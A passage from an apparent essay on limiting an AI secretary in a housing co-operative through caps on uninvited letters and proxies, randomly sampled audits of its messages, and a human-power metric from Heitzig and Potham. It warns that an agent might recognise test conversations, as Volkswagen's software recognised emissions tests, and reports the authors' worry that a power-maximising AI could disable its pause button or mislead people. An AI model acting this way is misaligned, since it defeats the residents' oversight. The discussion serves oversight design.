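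Counting people can still lead to disputes. The online shop Zalando reported more than 83 million monthly users in the EU, then argued that only about 30 million counted, because the others had not seen offers from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't tell the two groups apart.

Spending limits would suit AI agents badly. They work for political parties because reaching voters costs money, but an AI secretary can write 200 personal letters for very little. A limit on the number of people an agent may approach uninvited, similar to the European thresholds, would be harder to get around.

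### Separate ceilings and sampled audits

The co-operative could therefore set several limits instead of a single total. The secretary might hold at most five proxies, approach at most 20 residents uninvited about any motion, and need the chair and treasurer to sign any loan.

An agent could still combine several modest allowances to decide one vote. But within a single ballot, the co-operative can count every effect in votes and add them without weights. Suppose each letter about the loan raises a resident's chance of supporting it by 6 percentage points, and each resident won over brings in two others. Twenty letters then add 20 × 0.06 × 3 = 3.6 supporters on average. With five proxies as well, the secretary can bring about nine votes to the motion. With 30 proxies and a letter to all 200 residents, it could bring about 42, even if nobody passed the message on. If nine is too many, the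 committee can lower the limit on letters or proxies.

Ceilings don't cover what the messages say, so a person would have to read some of them. Suppose the committee checks a randomly chosen tenth of the secretary's messages. If five messages are misleading, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 misleading messages, it is 88 per cent. Splitting a misleading campaign into more messages therefore makes it easier to catch, whereas with M it makes the campaign harder to catch. The checker would need to read the whole exchange with the resident who received each sampled message, since one message from a long series may look harmless.

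The secretary also mustn't know which messages the committee will check. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and cut emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The committee should choose its sample after the messages have gone out, and shouldn't rely on test conversations that an agent could recognise.

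A check like this can reveal a false claim or a missing quotation, but it can't measure a six-point effect. Honest letters that persuade too many people would pass it, so the co-operative also needs the ceilings.

### A floor under residents' power

The co-operative could also measure what residents are still able to do, and stop the secretary from reducing it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a way to measure this. They list the goals a person might have, estimate the probability V that she could reach each one, and define her power as

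W = log₂ Σ V²,

where the sum runs over all the goals. The unit is the bit. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose among four results, each with only an even chance of happening, has log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours options people can rely on.

This measure can register things that M misses. If the secretary hides one of four roofing quotations, the committee's power falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or 1.58, even if the members would never have chosen that firm. The measure can also register deception. Suppose a well-informed resident has a 0.9 probability of getting the heating arrangement she wants, whether that means signing or refusing. Her power is log₂ (2 × 0.81), or 0.70 bits. If a misleading letter lowers both probabilities to 0.6, her power falls to −0.47 bits.

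Heitzig and Potham use the measure as an objective rather than a limit. Their AI system tries to increase human power, and it combines people's scores so that power for the weakest counts most. Each person adds 2 to the power of −ξW to a penalty, where W is the person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the system protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options raises the penalty by 0.5. Giving more power to another person who has one bit always lowers it by less than 0.5, so the trade is never worth making. But giving two such people enough power would lower it by almost 1, which would make the trade worthwhile. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proves that the protection holds against gains to k others if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one resident against gains to the other 199, ξ would have to be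 at least 7.6.

Heitzig and Potham expect that a system that maximises human power might also disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful, or mislead people about one another's behaviour if that left them better able to reach their goals. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Their one experiment was a small gridworld in which a robot had to help a person behind a locked door. In all five runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. The later paper is purely theoretical and includes a request for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

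A floor avoids some of this, because the secretary gains nothing by raising residents' power above it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, but warns that this may be impossible. If a burst pipe closes half the building, residents lose power whatever the secretary does. The co-operative could instead require that residents have at least as much power as they would have had without the secretary, but it would then need a baseline again.

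The measure counts every possible goal equally, so the list of goals acts as a set of weights, even though bits look like the common unit that the ledger lacked. If the list has ten entries for the colour of the bicycle racks and two for the loan, choosing a colour counts for more than choosing whether to borrow.

The co-operative could set a simpler floor, without a formula, by requiring that every resident be able to put a motion on the agenda, read all the quotations, vote in person and take part in dismissing the secretary, all without the secretary's help. It could test this by switching the secretary off for one week a year. The test would also show whether residents had forgotten how to run the building, which charges for individual letters would not.

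A floor does little about honest persuasion, though. After an accurate letter about heating, each resident can still sign or refuse, so the 12 extra contracts do not change her power.
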